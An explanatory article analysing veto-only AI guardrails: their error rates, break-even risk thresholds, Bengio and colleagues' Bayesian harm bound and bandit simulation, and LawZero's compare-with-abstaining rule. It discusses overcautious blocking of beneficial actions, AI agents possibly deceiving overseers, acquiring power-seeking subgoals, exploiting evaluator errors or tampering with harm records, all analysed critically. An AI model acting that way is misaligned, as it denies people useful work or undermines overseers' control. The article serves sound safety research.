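# Harms of inaction from evaluators that can only veto AI actions

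## What a veto-only evaluator decides and what it leaves out

A veto-only evaluator is a component of an AI system that judges the actions another system proposes. It predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. If that probability is too high, it blocks the action before it takes effect. It cannot propose actions itself, and its rule ignores the good an action would do. AI developers usually call such a component a guardrail. The system it checks is typically an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages with little supervision.

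Blocking an action can itself do damage. If an agent was about to repair a faulty server, a block leaves the fault in place. Any harm the fault then causes is a harm of omission, meaning harm that happens because nobody took the action that would have prevented it. Safety sometimes justifies that harm, but not always. Judging whether it does requires estimates of what the action would achieve and what would happen without it, and a veto-only evaluator uses neither. Designers leave these estimates out deliberately because they worry about goal pursuit, in which an AI system chooses its outputs for the future they bring about. An evaluator that weighed benefits might start to do the same.

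### From proposal to default

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement for Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts the world but does not act in it. A proposer, usually an AI agent, suggests an action, and the evaluator estimates the probability that the action leads to harm. Because safety rules are ambiguous, Scientist AI first works out the plausible readings of a rule, then estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them. This makes the estimate cautious. If three readings each carry a 1% chance of violation and the violations never coincide, the combined probability is 3%.

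The evaluator rejects an action if it estimates the risk to be above a threshold, the highest risk that the designers accept. The default is whatever happens after a rejection. Bengio and colleagues suggest handing the task to a simpler AI that stays within narrower bounds, or deferring to a human. In other systems, the default is to stop or do nothing.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) presents a working veto-only evaluator for agents that operate a desktop computer. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, served as the agent and another, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, as the evaluator. Before each step, the evaluator received the user's instruction, the state of the screen and the proposed action, and it marked the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Only allowed actions went ahead. After a block, the agent received a short reason and could revise its proposal up to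 twice. If the evaluator also rejected the third proposal, the run ended, so the default in this system is an unfinished task.

Many commercial guardrails follow a simpler rule, which *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) sets out for services such as OpenAI's Moderation API and Azure Content Safety. The guardrail computes a risk score for an output, passes the output if the score is at or below a preset threshold, and otherwise returns nothing. An output that could save a life is treated the same as one that is merely amusing if their scores are equal. Kuamr and colleagues, who work for a company that sells guardrails, do measure how much a guardrail reduces usefulness, but they do so afterwards and on average, so the measurement plays no part in the decision about any single output.

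The design is attractive because the evaluator is meant to predict the consequences of an action without having goals of its own. An AI agent has both foresight and goals, and Bengio and colleagues regard this combination as the dangerous one. An agent that learns by maximising a reward is likely to acquire subgoals such as preserving itself and gaining power, since these help with almost any goal, and a capable agent may deceive the people who check on it. On their account, a full agent has intelligence, the means to affect the world, and goals, while Scientist AI keeps only the intelligence. Such an evaluator could forecast that a plan ends in disaster and would have no motive to distort the forecast, because it would have no plan of its own to protect. Whether training can reliably produce such a predictor is unsettled, and Bengio and colleagues list the possible emergence of hidden agency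 among the problems they are still working on.

### Right and wrong blocks

An evaluator that can only pass or block actions has four possible outcomes. If an action should go ahead, passing it is a right pass and blocking it is a false block. If the action should not go ahead, blocking it is a right block and passing it is a missed harm.

All four outcomes occurred in Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's trial of 45 tasks, each of which offered a tempting unsafe shortcut and a safe way to finish. Without the evaluator, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and failed to finish 2. The number of safe completions stayed the same because the evaluator's objections turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted one that the agent had completed safely without the evaluator. The evaluator also halted another unsafe run. In total,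 there were two right blocks, one false block, 15 missed harms and 27 right passes. Only three runs changed, which is too few to settle whether this evaluator did more good than harm, but it missed most of the unsafe behaviour.

Better engineering can reduce both kinds of error but cannot eliminate both in general. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this by supposing that a guardrail blocks every dangerous program and no harmless one. Anyone could then find out whether a program is dangerous by submitting it and seeing whether it was blocked, but computability theory shows that no general procedure can determine this. The proof covers all possible programs, so it does not show how often a guardrail errs on the actions that agents actually propose.

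Measured error rates vary between evaluators. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), five guardrail configurations each made between 36 and 87 false blocks and between 20 and 488 wrong approvals over 2,000 turns of conversation. The configuration with 20 wrong approvals made 82 false blocks and the one with 488 made 87, so one evaluator can be worse than another on both counts. For any given evaluator, though, moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested a guardrail signal on agents that use software tools. At the settings that flagged no harmless action, the signal missed 75% of unauthorised actions with the language model Llama and 62.5% with Gemma. Settings that caught more unauthorised actions also flagged more harmless ones.

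A missed harm leaves damage and usually a victim, but after a false block nobody can observe how the action would have turned out. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of lending, where the lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same pattern in decisions made by applying a threshold to a score, where outcomes become known only for the cases that pass.

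An evaluator's record will probably contain evidence of missed harms but very little evidence of false blocks, so anyone who adjusts the threshold by that record will tend to make it stricter. Users may complain about a block, but a complaint does not show what the blocked action would have done. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan could identify their one false block because they had also run every task without the evaluator, a comparison that is rarely available outside an experiment.

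### The break-even probability

Whether an action should go ahead depends on more than the probability of harm, p. Let L be the loss if the harm occurs, B the benefit of the action, and D the expected loss under the default, which is the loss to expect if the evaluator blocks. Assume that all these amounts are in the same units and that the benefit arrives whether or not the harm does. Acting is then worth B − pL on average, and blocking is worth −D. Acting is better when

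B − pL > −D

which rearranges to

p < (B + D) / L.

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, at which acting and the default are equally good. A larger benefit or a worse default raises it, and a larger potential loss lowers it.

Medicine has a well-known version of this calculation. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates a model by Pauker and Kassirer in which a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Treating and not treating are equally good when the probability of disease is at a threshold of 1 / (1 + b/h), where b is the net benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease and h is the net harm to one who does not. If the benefit is ten times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability above about 9%. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. The threshold also depends on the patient's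 values. In the formula that Djulbegovic and colleagues derive, giving the harms of treatment twice the weight doubles the threshold.

In medicine a high probability of disease favours acting, whereas for an evaluator a high probability of harm counts against it, but in both cases the threshold depends on the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* contrasts malaria with a suspicious lesion in the lung. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy for the lesion, so no single threshold would serve for both.

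A guardrail with a fixed threshold still applies the same cut-off to every action. If it blocks every action with more than a 1% probability of harm, that cut-off is correct only when the potential loss is exactly a hundred times the sum of B and D. For other actions, the guardrail makes the wrong decision whenever the probability of harm falls between 1% and the break-even probability. In the following invented cases, the evaluator's prediction of harm is exactly right.

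| Action | p | L | B | D | Break-even | Decision at 1% | Expected cost of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, modest risk | 2% | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10% | Block | 8 |
| Nearly pointless, small risk | 0.5% | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1% | Pass | 0.4 |
| Repair of an existing fault | 2% | 100 | 1 | 5 | 6% | Block | 4 |
| Small benefit, possible catastrophe | 0.5% | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0 | 0.001% | Pass | 4,990 |

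The useful action has a benefit of 10 and an average harm of 2, so blocking it forfeits a net benefit of 8. The nearly pointless one has a benefit of 0.1 and a harm of 0.5, so allowing it does a net harm of 0.4. The repair looks barely worthwhile on its own benefit alone, but the fault will do a harm of 5 if nobody repairs it. A fixed threshold therefore blocks some actions it should allow and allows some it should block, and more accurate forecasting would not change these results.

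Making the threshold depend on severity alone changes only one of the four decisions. If the evaluator blocks any action whose expected loss, pL, is greater than 1, it now blocks the possible catastrophe, which has an expected loss of 5,000. That is a large improvement, but the rule still needs B to get the useful and the pointless action right, and both B and D to get the repair right.

### Why strictness suits catastrophic harm

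The last row of the table is also the best argument for a strict veto. When the possible loss is 1,000,000 and the benefit is 10, the break-even probability is one in 100,000 (0.001%), and an evaluator is right to block anything riskier. Ignoring benefits matters little at these stakes. Raising the benefit tenfold, to 100, lifts the break-even probability only to 0.01%, and probably no forecaster could reliably tell a 0.01% risk from a 0.001% one. In practice, the evaluator can simply block whenever catastrophe is plausible. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose can similarly raise a warning if harm is plausible under any reasonable reading of the safety goals, even when the estimated probability is below the threshold.

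They defend this caution with the precautionary principle, under which people should evaluate a risk carefully before taking it when its severity is extreme and its likelihood unknown. They cite the principle's use for geoengineering and for research that can make pathogens more dangerous. They also cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from superintelligent AI above 10%. The argument does not depend on these figures, since a far smaller probability would also justify caution.

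The argument requires the potential loss to be roughly that large. Most of an agent's daily actions could not cause a catastrophe, and a threshold suited to engineered pathogens will be much too strict for calendar entries. The argument also requires blocking to be a safe default. If blocking carries an expected loss of 50,000, the break-even probability in the same example rises from 0.001% to about 5%. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) assume that withholding an output is the conservative option and leave the threshold for other settings to separate analysis. Where both acting and blocking could end in disaster, precaution alone does not favour either.

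### Four sources of loss

A veto can cost more than it saves for several reasons, and it helps to keep them apart because they have different remedies.

The evaluator may overestimate an action's risk. An action with a true risk of 0.5% fails a 1% threshold if the evaluator estimates 2%. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail that checks an agent's tool calls, analyzes 575 errors, of which 307 were false alarms. Of these false alarms, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools, and in another 25.7% the agent encountered something suspicious but handled it safely. Some designs overestimate risk on purpose. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging actions by a cautious upper bound on their risk. Better prediction reduces the loss from vetoing acceptable actions, at least when the overestimate is unintentional.

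The loss from leaving benefits out of the rule remains even when prediction is perfect, as in the invented cases above. Removing this loss means giving the evaluator some estimate of B and D, and doing so might reintroduce goal pursuit.

**A veto-only evaluator cannot propose a safer action.** It may correctly block a dangerous action that a small change would make safe. Suppose an action has a benefit of 10, a potential loss of 100 and a 20% probability of harm. Acting loses 10 on average, so the block is right if doing nothing is harmless. A modified version with the same benefit and a 1% probability of harm would be worth 9, but the block gains none of that value. A count of right and false blocks misses this loss because the block counts as right. In the trial by Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, every task had a safe route to completion, yet two runs ended without finding it, even though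 the evaluator gave reasons for its objections. The agent in *StepGuard* gets less information, since it is prompted to reflect on the blocked action without seeing the guardrail's reasoning.

**Displacement.** People can respond to a block by switching to a less guarded tool or setting. Suppose an action has a benefit of 10, a potential loss of 100 and a 12% probability of harm. Acting loses 2 on average, so if the default is harmless, the evaluator should block it. But if the user then does the same thing with an unguarded tool, where the probability of harm is 20%, the expected loss is 10 and the block has made matters worse. In the formula, D is then 10, which raises the break-even probability to 20%. If only one user in ten switches, D is 1 and the break-even probability is 11%, so the evaluator should still block the action. Whether blocking is right depends on how many users switch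 and which alternative they choose, and an evaluator that examines one proposed action at a time has no information about either.

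## A Bayesian guardrail that rejected almost every action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024, revised 2025) describes a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm. From many theories of how the world works, it uses the most pessimistic one that the evidence has not yet made implausible. Under certain conditions, this estimate is very likely to be at least as high as the true probability of harm. In a small simulation, however, the guardrail rejected almost every action at its most cautious settings.

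### Many theories instead of one

Bengio set out the idea in February 2024 in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. Ordinary training tends to settle on one explanation of the data even when several others fit equally well. If that explanation is wrong, the system may be confident that an unsafe action is safe. Bengio proposes an AI that keeps track of every plausible explanation and rejects an action if any of them predicts major harm. If the correct explanation is among them and none predicts harm, the action is safe.

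The 2024 paper makes this precise with Bayesian statistics. A theory assigns a probability to everything the evaluator might observe and to harm, which either happens or does not. Each theory starts with a prior, the probability that the evaluator gives it before seeing any data. As data arrive, the evaluator raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well and lowers the probability of the others. The updated probability is the theory's posterior.

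Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which one. Averaging the experts' forecasts is like taking a vote, in which the expert who is right may be outnumbered. But the highest forecast can never be lower than the correct one. The evaluator can leave out experts whose theories fit the data badly, but it is hard to decide how bad the fit must be.

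Bengio considers overlooking the correct theory a serious danger, because the AI could then be confidently wrong about harm. He calls keeping a false theory that predicts catastrophe "not too worrisome", since it only makes the AI more conservative than it should be. This ranking assumes that rejecting an action does little harm.

### Two bounds on the true risk

Proposition 3.3 in the revised paper covers the simpler case, in which the observations are independent draws from a source that never changes. For a given action, let w(τ) be the posterior of theory τ and h(τ) the probability of harm under that theory. The evaluator finds the theory τ̃ with the largest product w(τ) × h(τ), which is both fairly plausible and fairly alarming. After enough data,

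h(τ*) ≤ h(τ̃),

where τ* is the true theory. The proof is short. With enough independent data, the true theory ends up with the highest posterior, so w(τ̃) is no larger than w(τ*). Yet τ̃ has the largest product, so its predicted harm must be at least as high as the true theory's. The proposition establishes that some amount of data is enough, but not how much.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it sees depends on what it has done. Proposition 4.5 drops that assumption. The evaluator ranks the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest and keeps the theory in place n if

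w(τₙ) ≥ α × [w(τ₁) + w(τ₂) + … + w(τₙ)].

The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only the top theory stays on the list, and as α shrinks the list takes in less and less plausible theories. The evaluator's estimate of risk is the highest h(τ) on the list. If α is smaller than δ × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ

h(τ*) ≤ the highest h(τ) on the list,

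at every step and for every action. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

Misleading data can lower the true theory's posterior, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. The proof relies on this bound, which Bengio and colleagues explain with a share whose price nobody expects to rise. The chance that the price ever reaches twenty times what a buyer paid is at most one in twenty, because otherwise buying the share would be profitable on average. So if α is small enough, the true theory very probably stays on the list, and then the highest forecast on the list is at least as high as the true one.

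Suppose an evaluator has three theories about a proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted harm | Posterior × harm | Posterior needed at α = 0.05 | Posterior needed at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.045 | 0.0090 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0016 | 0.049 | 0.0098 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.0120 | 0.050 | 0.0100 |

At α = 0.05, theory C is excluded because its posterior of 0.02 is below 0.05, and the estimated risk is theory B's 0.02. At α = 0.01, theory C is included and the estimate rises to 0.60. The rule from Proposition 3.3 also gives 0.60, since theory C has the largest product of posterior and forecast. The average of the forecasts, weighted by posterior, is 0.0145. With a 5% threshold, the action passes if the guardrail uses α = 0.05 or the posterior average, but fails if it uses α = 0.01 or Proposition 3.3.

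If the posteriors are trustworthy, the average is the right probability to compare with the break-even probability. Take an action with a benefit of 10, a potential loss of 100 and a harmless default, which breaks even at a 10% risk. At a risk of 0.0145, rejecting the action forfeits 8.55 on average. But if theory C is true, the real risk is 60%, and acting loses 50 on average. Bengio and colleagues want protection in that case as well, which means also rejecting the action if theory C is false, a possibility to which the evaluator assigns a 98% probability.

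The choice of estimate matters much less for a possible catastrophe, because 0.0145 and 0.60 are both far above the break-even probability. Pessimism is harmful mainly for actions with moderate stakes, where the average is below the break-even probability and the pessimistic estimate is above it.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling problem called a bandit. The player chooses among options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and must learn their payouts by trying them. This bandit had ten arms, each with a random selection of ten possible features. The agent could see each arm's features but not which ones added to the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that did, and individual rewards varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

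Each feature either added to the reward or did not, so there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible theories, each recorded as a vector of ten zeros and ones. All started with the same prior, and the agent updated its posteriors after every pull. It chose arms at random, favouring those it expected to give more reward. An episode lasted at most 25 pulls.

The bandit exploded, ending the episode, if a single reward exceeded a fixed level. Bengio and colleagues set this level at the expected average reward of the best of the ten arms, which is a little over 4. Pulling an arm with an average reward of 4 therefore caused an explosion nearly half the time, compared with about 2% of the time for an arm with an average of 2. The most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous, which was meant to imitate situations where a user's aim, such as profit, conflicts with safety. In many real tasks the useful actions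 are not especially dangerous, so the simulation may exaggerate how much reward an agent must give up for safety.

Each of the four guardrails blocked any arm whose estimated chance of exploding was above a threshold. The first used the rule from Proposition 3.3, the second used the rule from Proposition 4.5 at various values of α, and the third used the posterior average. The fourth, the "cheating" guardrail, had access to the hidden vector, so its estimates were exact. If a guardrail rejected all ten arms, the episode ended.

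Over 10,000 episodes at several thresholds, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail's results depended strongly on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so the agent rarely died but earned little. Raising the threshold did not fix this, because its risk estimates tended to be well above the true risks. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed more like the posterior average, sometimes with less reward and more deaths and sometimes with more reward and fewer deaths. The Proposition 3.3 guardrail was about as conservative as the Proposition 4.5 guardrail at low α, although the simulation violated its assumption of independent data.

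As α rose and the guardrail loosened, the agent collected more reward despite dying more often. The trend reversed only at high α with a threshold of 10%, where early deaths cut too many episodes short. In the first version of the paper, Bengio and colleagues reported only that a high α led to early death and little reward. That version set the explosion level separately for each episode, at the average reward of its best arm, so every episode contained an arm that exploded half the time. The revision uses one level for all episodes, so some are fairly safe, which may be why risky play earns more reward in that version. How much reward the agent loses through caution therefore depends on a detail of the simulation.

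The cheating guardrail shows how a veto-only evaluator performs with perfect forecasts. It allowed almost no deaths at low enough thresholds but many at a threshold of 10%. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent which takes a 10% risk on every pull has a 93% chance of dying within 25 pulls. Keeping the risk for a whole episode to 5% would require a risk of only about 0.2% per pull. This is a good reason to set a strict threshold when an agent takes many actions.

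Rejecting every arm forfeits the reward from all the remaining pulls, just as an explosion does. If lost reward were all that mattered, rejecting every arm would be as bad as an explosion, the break-even probability would be at least 100%, and any pull would be better than none. Rejecting every arm makes sense only if an explosion stands for something worse than lost reward, as it surely does. Bengio and colleagues report deaths and reward separately and do not say how much reward a death is worth, so their results show a trade-off but not which α is best.

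### Why the guarantee requires so much caution

Proposition 4.5 holds only if α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory. In the bandit, every vector has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. A guardrail that meets this condition starts with all 1,024 vectors on its list, because they are equally plausible before the first pull.

For any arm, the most pessimistic vector is one in which every feature of the arm adds to its reward. A typical arm has five features, so the guardrail treats it as if its average reward were 5 and its chance of exploding were more than 80%. With a 10% threshold, the guardrail accepts only arms with two features or fewer. In 57% of episodes, every arm has more than two features, so the guardrail ends the episode before the first pull. A guardrail using the posterior average would accept arms with up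 to four features.

| Threshold | Episodes that end before the first pull, posterior average | Episodes that end before the first pull, α below 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 57% |
| 1% | 57% | 90% |

These percentages are calculated from the simulation's rules, not measured, but they show how the low rewards can arise. An agent that never pulls an arm doesn't gather the evidence that would make its guardrail less pessimistic.

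Even when the agent pulls arms, evidence accumulates slowly. At α = 0.00005, a false theory leaves the list only once it is about 20,000 times less probable than all the theories ranked above it combined. Suppose a false vector starts out as probable as the true one and overstates an arm's average reward by 1. Each pull of that arm typically multiplies the odds against the false vector by about 1.65, so reaching 20,000 to 1 takes around 20 pulls. An episode has only 25 pulls, spread over ten arms. The guardrail can discard the least accurate theories fairly quickly, because ruling out a vector that is wrong by 2 takes only about five pulls.

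A realistic evaluator would need far more than 1,024 theories. Bengio suggests a prior that halves with every extra bit needed to write a theory down. Under that rule, a true theory 100 bits long has a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰, and 95% confidence requires α to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². With α that low, almost any theory that predicts disaster and fits the data would stay on the list. A better proof could not relax the condition much in general, because Bengio and colleagues construct an example in which the true theory's posterior falls almost as low as the bound allows. Designers can still pick a larger α, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

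The guarantee also requires the true theory to be among those the evaluator considers. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft posted online, objects that checking this is as hard as the original safety problem, and that the bound has no fallback if the condition fails. The second objection is a little too strong because, as the revised paper notes, with independent data the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can be close to the truth about past observations and badly wrong about harm. Adding more theories makes it more likely that the true one is included, but it also leaves each theory with a smaller prior and gives the guardrail more grounds to reject actions.

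Implausible theories can still be worth keeping. Suppose that under one theory an outcome is harmful whenever harm occurs, and under another only when somebody records the harm. The two make the same predictions while the records are accurate, so accurate data can't distinguish them. They differ on an action that would corrupt the records, which is harmful only under the first theory. With a small enough α, both theories very probably remain on the list until the records fail, so the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering. If the guardrail kept only the more plausible theory, it might discard the first one and allow the tampering.

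### Errors on the dangerous actions

In practice, a larger α often gives a safe estimate even when the guarantee does not apply. Bengio and colleagues ran another 10,000 episodes in which the agent chose arms uniformly at random, with no rejections and no deaths, and recorded how often the estimate from Proposition 4.5 was higher than the true risk. The guaranteed minimum for this frequency is 1 − α/P(τ*). At α = 0.01 this minimum is about −9, so there is effectively no guarantee. At larger values of α, the measured frequency was well above the guaranteed minimum.

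However, a guardrail with a high α usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true risk of 50%. Its many overestimates were for milder actions. Someone who looked only at the overall frequency of overestimates would conclude that the guardrail was cautious, although it was most likely to fail on the actions it most needed to block.

A probable reason is that an arm is dangerous when unusually many of its features contribute to its reward. After a few pulls, the most plausible vectors mostly predict an ordinary number, and at high α the list contains few others that could correct this. Lowering α adds vectors that predict the danger, but they also predict danger from safe arms. In this design, an evaluator that catches more dangerous actions will therefore tend to block more harmless ones.

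The harm from a high α depends on both kinds of error. An overestimate matters only if it pushes a worthwhile action above the risk threshold, and an underestimate only if it puts a bad action below it. With a threshold of 10%, estimating a 50% risk at 30% leads to the right decision, while estimating a 5% risk at 15% leads to the wrong one. The frequency of overestimates is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions a guardrail gets wrong.

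### Learning from a mentor

Bengio and colleagues list "upper-bounding overcautiousness" first among six open problems, as does Bengio's own summary of the paper, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. The aim is an evaluator that neither underestimates harm nor massively overestimates it, with a limit on how much its caution hampers the agent. More data alone may not achieve this, because some simple theories can fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions. If a guardrail blocks a harmless action because of such a theory, nobody sees that the action would have turned out well, so the theory isn't ruled out.

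Most of the other open problems concern whether anyone could build the evaluator at all. The simulation could calculate every posterior exactly because it had only 1,024 theories. A real system would have to approximate the posteriors, search for a sufficiently pessimistic theory while the agent waits, and turn a rule written in ordinary language into a probability of harm. A co-author who introduced Bengio's summary, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), on an AI safety forum agrees that obtaining such an evaluator is the hard part. The approximation will also contain errors that an agent might learn to exploit, and adding a safety margin to allow for them will make the guardrail reject even more actions.

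To reduce overcaution, Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, citing Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Demonstrations provide evidence that would otherwise be missing because the guardrail blocks the actions that would produce it. In the example with three theories, suppose the mentor takes the disputed action once and no harm follows. Theory C gave that outcome a probability of 40%, so its posterior falls from 0.02 to about 0.008. At α = 0.01, theory C drops off the list and the estimated risk falls from 0.60 to 0.02. At α = 0.00005, the mentor would need to demonstrate the action seven times before theory C dropped off.

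This works well because theory C predicts harm that is frequent and quick to appear. If a theory predicts a 1% chance of catastrophe, it takes about 69 safe demonstrations to halve its odds relative to a theory that predicts no harm. Demonstrations give no evidence against a theory that predicts harm only years later, or only when the agent acts rather than the mentor. The mentor must also know which actions are safe. That may be a reasonable assumption for routine work, but it is doubtful for tasks that people give to an AI because nobody can do them well.

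A mentor can also answer questions instead of giving demonstrations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. Most learning algorithms with proven performance try every kind of behaviour, on the assumption that they can recover from mistakes. This agent can't do that, because some of its mistakes would be irreparable. Its payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and its goal is to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Small risks add up when they recur, so a 99.9% chance of safety in each of 1,000 rounds leaves only a 37% chance of getting through all of them.

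Plaut and colleagues first show that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor for ever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They then give an algorithm that works if the mentor's behaviour comes from a class of policies that could be learned in a setting without catastrophic risk. Its rate of questions and its regret, the shortfall in performance against a reference policy, both approach zero as the number of rounds grows. Both properties matter, since an agent that never stopped asking would be safe but would save its mentor no work.

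The result applies in the long run, and an agent may need to ask many questions first. It also covers a narrower aim than most agents have, because the payoff counts only avoiding catastrophe and ignores ordinary benefits. But the result does not assume that inaction is safe. If the agent has the option of doing nothing, that option has a payoff like any other, which is low when inaction would lead to catastrophe. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues could in principle estimate the risk of doing nothing as it does for any other action, but its rule does not require this. A 2026 guardrail from LawZero, a Montréal organisation to which Bengio and three of his co-authors belong, does compare acting with abstaining.

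Asking the mentor for help delays an action that would otherwise be rejected, which is a large improvement if the mentor answers in time. But if an agent asks permission to repair a server and the answer takes an hour, a fault that does its damage in ten minutes does as much harm as if the repair had been rejected.

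## LawZero's guardrail, which compares acting with abstaining

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI and use it to check other AI systems. Two papers describe versions of this guardrail. The 2025 version would reject an action if its estimated risk is too high. The 2026 version would estimate the risk of a harmful event both for acting and for abstaining, and reject the action only if acting is sufficiently worse. It could therefore allow a risky action that prevents a greater risk. The system is still under development, and according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the C$300 million from the two governments will pay for the next phase.

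### The 2025 proposal

Bengio and colleagues intend the 2025 guardrail for both general agents and narrow systems, such as tools for medical diagnosis. They require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, since a more capable AI could find ways around it. In the short term, they would adapt existing language models. Later, they would train a predictor from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people might also have picked up human-like goals.

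The threshold applies only to the proposed action. If a rejected task goes to a simpler AI or to a human, the guardrail does not estimate the harm that the simpler AI would do or that would occur while the human was deciding. With a 1% threshold, the guardrail would reject an action with a 4% risk of harm and send the task to the fallback, even if the fallback had a 10% risk.

The guardrail would sometimes block for reasons other than a forecast of harm. The probability of an answer given some premise is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of the premise. If the premise is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so no answer is wrong, and a hidden agent could use that freedom to influence people. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the guardrail reject contradictory premises. It could also reject very improbable premises, especially if harm could result.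 That would be a problem for emergency planners, who need answers about improbable disasters.

Parts of the proposal go beyond a veto. Bengio and colleagues write that the guardrail could replace a dangerous action instead of blocking it, point towards the safest option, or suggest safer behaviour during an agent's training. But the decision rule can only reject actions, so something else would have to find the replacement.

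### The 2026 rule

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) separates prediction from decision. A trained model, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Ordinary program code, the Scaffold, then decides whether to release that answer. If the Scaffold withholds it, it returns a "no prediction" symbol, which can trigger a fallback. Most of the paper is about releasing answers, but Bengio and colleagues treat an answer as one kind of action, and the guardrail can also check other kinds.

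The designers first name a harmful event H, which either happens or does not. The Predictor then estimates two probabilities:

- r, the probability of H if the system releases the answer or takes the action
- b, the probability of H if it abstains.

When the Predictor estimates r and b, it has to distinguish what the decision would cause from what is only correlated with it. For example, buildings with fire engines outside are more likely to be on fire than other buildings, but sending a fire engine does not start a fire.

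The guardrail compares the two probabilities as log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 10% gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The guardrail blocks when

ln[r / (1 − r)] − ln[b / (1 − b)] ≥ α.

The designers choose α. At α = 1, the guardrail blocks anything that multiplies the odds of H by about 2.72 or more. At α = 0.1, it blocks anything that raises those odds by about 10.5% or more.

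Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so Bengio and colleagues clip the probabilities first. They choose a small number ε, raise any probability below ε to ε, and lower any above 1 − ε to 1 − ε.

The rule can give very different decisions from a fixed threshold. The following invented cases ignore clipping for the moment.

| Case | Risk if the system abstains | Risk if it acts | Change in log-odds | Fixed 1% threshold | Relative rule, α = 1 |
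|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action that reduces the harm | 10% | 4% | −0.98 | Block | Pass |
| Tenfold rise in a rare catastrophe | 0.0001% | 0.001% | +2.30 | Pass | Block |
| Large rise in a common harm | 10% | 20% | +0.81 | Block | Pass |
| Toxin recipe, little known | 1% | 30% | +3.75 | Block | Block |
| Toxin recipe, widely known | 29% | 30% | +0.05 | Block | Pass |

In the first case, the action's 4% risk is well above the fixed threshold, but blocking the action would leave people with a 10% risk. The relative rule correctly allows the action. In the second case, the action raises the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000. The relative rule blocks the action, however large its benefit, even though the risk is far below the fixed threshold.

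The last two cases extend an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause a harmful event, which LawZero calls "clearly much too high", so the system withholds the answer. LawZero explains that the guardrail also estimates the risk of releasing nothing, but gives no number for it in the example. The decision depends on that number, because withholding the answer lowers the risk by 29 percentage points if the risk without it is 1%, but by only one point if the risk without it is 29%.

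### Ratios and expected harm

The relative rule includes part of the break-even calculation that a fixed threshold leaves out. Suppose H is the only harm at stake and causes a loss of L. The default then has an expected loss of D = bL, and the condition for acting, p < (B + D) / L, becomes

r − b < B / L.

Acting is worthwhile if the added probability of harm is small enough relative to the benefit. The guardrail has an estimate of b, so it can account for the harm that would happen anyway. But it has no estimate of B, and it limits a ratio of odds, whereas the break-even condition limits a difference between probabilities.

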